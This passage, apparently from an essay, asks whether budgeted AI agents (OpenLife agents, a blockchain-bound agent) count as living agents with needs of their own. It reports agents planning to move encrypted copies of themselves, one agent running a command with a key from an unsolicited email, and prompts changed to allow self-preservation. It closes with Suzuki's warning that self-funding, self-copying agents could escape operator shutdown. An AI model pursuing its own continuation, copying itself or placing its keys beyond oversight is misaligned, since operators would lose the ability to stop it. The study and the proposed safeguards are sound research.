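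As money ran short, the agents switched from posting in bulk to writing that only they could produce, and they looked for platforms that suited them better. One of them, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how far they trusted each contact. They also designed a procedure for the group to confirm that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere.

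The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day, and they report no deaths. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of sami's essays. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside an assigned task.

Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. In late April they removed a default instruction that the agent had no goals of its own and should not pursue self-preservation, and they told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted messages increased steeply afterwards, but the researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. They kept adding sensors, tools and memory processes during the run,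 often at the agents' request. People opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures, and the agents could find out about the experiment. No comparison group received the same instructions without a budget, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of running out of budget affected the agents' behavior.

The researchers also report that the agents became individuals. They converted each agent's unprompted output into lists of numbers representing its content, then measured how well the outputs of different agents separated into clusters. Separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, though the agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation with one another. The agents differed as two newspapers differ in what they cover, which is not the kind of individuality that the individuality condition requires.

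### An agent bound to a key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, approached individuality through cryptography. The agent is a small neural network on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers check. Its 416 weights are all computed from a secret key. At each step, the agent's host computer supplies a proof that the network is still using the weights registered at the start, and the blockchain rejects the step if the proof fails, so nobody can swap the network unnoticed. In one test, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, during which its host software restarted twice and the blockchain rejected no steps.

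This makes the agent easy to identify. Suzuki explicitly says that the agent's individuality consists of identifiability and persistence under a key, not self-production.

A second version adds a running cost of 10,000 units of currency, which the program deducts from the agent's account at each step. The program rejects further steps once the balance falls to 10 million. Over 168 steps the balance fell from 12 million to 10.32 million, which left enough for about 32 more. Suzuki also drained a disposable agent's account below the limit, and the program rejected its next step. The agents ran on a test network where the currency is worthless.

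The balance fell in a straight line because the deduction is the same whatever the network does. No output could earn the agent anything or reduce its costs, so it cannot act well or badly with respect to its own survival. A third version has internal drives, including one called "energy", but that variable is not connected to the account. Suzuki suggests linking the two in future.

Suzuki claims only to have built an economic precondition for survival. To have norms of its own, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets them, and an "externally wired halt-condition" does not provide that. The operator funds the agent and can halt it at any time by switching off the computer that generates the proofs. This arrangement counts against its agency because the agent contributes nothing to its own continuation, even while the operator leaves it alone. The operator's ability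 to halt it is not itself an objection, since a technician can also kill a bacterium with bleach.

### Whose need a budget creates

On the organisational account, a system's origins do not matter, so the simplest objection to all these projects, that somebody imposed the survival condition, fails. It also matters little that OpenLife's agents lived on resources supplied to them, since a bacterium in a laboratory dish does too.

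Whether an imposed rule such as a budget creates a real need depends on the kind of system it applies to. If a zookeeper fed a monkey only when it solved a puzzle, the monkey would need to solve puzzles because it already needed food. If the zookeeper resolved to smash a stone unless it rolled downhill by noon, the stone would have a condition for surviving but no need, because its own activity plays no part in holding it together.

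The model cell and an OpenLife agent respond differently when their supply stops, which shows that they are different kinds of system. The cell keeps decaying and eventually passes its point of no return. The agent has no such point, because the weights of its language model stay intact when its balance reaches zero, as do its memory and identity files. If someone added money a month later, the agent could resume from where it stopped.

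Laboratories can freeze bacteria and revive them later, but freezing is a special measure to stop a bacterium from falling apart, as it otherwise would within days or weeks without food. The agent's files stay intact without any such measure when the agent stops. Deleting them at a zero balance would make the agent's death permanent, but it would not make the agent precarious, because the files were in no danger of decaying.

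OpenLife's memory comes closest to decay, because background processes continually prune it and reassess its connections. A memory may therefore survive only if the agent keeps using it. But the pruning is part of the agent's own activity, so if all activity stops, the pruning stops too and the memory stays as it was.

A better defence is that the individual is the activity and not the files. A company's buildings also remain standing after it goes bankrupt, yet some companies have a reasonable claim to be agents. An AI agent could sustain itself as they do if its work paid for its computation. Let *g* be the amount it earns for each dollar it spends. If *g* is less than 1, a starting balance *B* pays for this much computation in total:

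B + gB + g²B + … = B/(1 − g)

With *g* = 0.5, a balance of $600 buys $1,200 of computation. At *g* = 1 or above, the agent can keep going as long as its market lasts. In the OpenLife run, *g* was very close to zero.

In such a case the budget would be more than a designer's rule, because commercial providers charge for computation and would stop serving an agent that nobody paid for, even if the researchers deleted their budget program. Suzuki's deduction, by contrast, is separate from the fees for using the blockchain, so the agent would cost just as much to run without it.

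To count as an agent, a system that pays its own running costs would also have to respond when its income fell, for instance by looking for different work. A computer that only mined cryptocurrency and paid its electricity bill would keep itself running just as a candle flame does. An AI agent that both paid its costs and responded to falling income would have about as good a claim to agency as a small company. Its claim might be better in one respect, since it would have no staff whose own purposes could explain why it carried on.

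A budget by itself is therefore one more designer's rule. It could become a need of the system's own if the system's activity produced what the budget measures and the activity would run down otherwise. None of the existing projects has reached that point, as the clauses of the 2009 definition make clear:

| System | Do its processes sustain one another? | Does it change its coupling? | Does the change help to sustain it? |
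|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic learner | No | Yes | No, it only brings variables closer to setpoints |
| LLM agent on the simulated grid | No | Yes | Only by the simulation's rule |
| OpenLife agent | Partly, since sessions and identity files shape each other | Yes | Barely, through saving and one sale |
| Blockchain agent with a running cost | No | Hardly | No |

### What a system would have to do

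To pass, a system would have to maintain processes that would otherwise run down, and adjust its behavior according to how close they are to failing. Experimenters could test both conditions, but they would need the comparison groups that OpenLife lacked.

Researchers could test self-maintenance by running pairs of identical agents that receive no allowance. One agent in each pair would keep its earnings, while the other's would go elsewhere. If the agents that kept their earnings regularly lasted longer, their activity would be helping to sustain them. People could buy the agents' work but could not repair the agents, because bacteria maintain their own membranes without outside repair.

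To test regulation, the experimenters could randomly give agents enough money for 2, 10 or 40 days and compare how hard they tried to save or earn. If those nearest to running out tried hardest, their behaviour would follow something like Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field. But a language model might do this merely because it was told that zero means death. So the experimenters should also leave the real cost out of some agents' prompts and give them a false rule instead, for example that they will die if they send more than ten messages a day. They could make a low balance slow these agents down before they stopped, to give them a chance to notice. An agent that regulated itself by its own needs should gradually drop the false rule after breaking it without harm, and start to respond to the real cost. Masumori and Ikegami's result with the "game" sentence gives some reason to expect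 that current models would be guided largely by the prompt's wording.

The system must also be able to adjust the standard. Suppose an agent spends $5 a day and starts saving when it has $50 left, which gives it ten days to find more income. If the price of computation doubles, the same trigger gives it only five days. This fixed rule has the same weakness as the model cell's fixed swimming trigger. An agent that regulated itself by its own viability would start saving earlier.

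Findings by Masumori and colleagues give reason to doubt that today's language models would do well on such tests. A model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding and solving those that matter for its own continuation. Better models may close that gap, which would carry risks. Suzuki warns that a single operator, who can now stop an agent, could no longer do so if the agent earned its own money, held its key out of any operator's reach and copied itself. Suzuki therefore wants a group to be able to vote to pause an agent before anyone adds the ability to earn and reproduce. The 2009 definition allows such a safeguard, because it requires an agent to maintain itself but does not require that it be impossible to stop.
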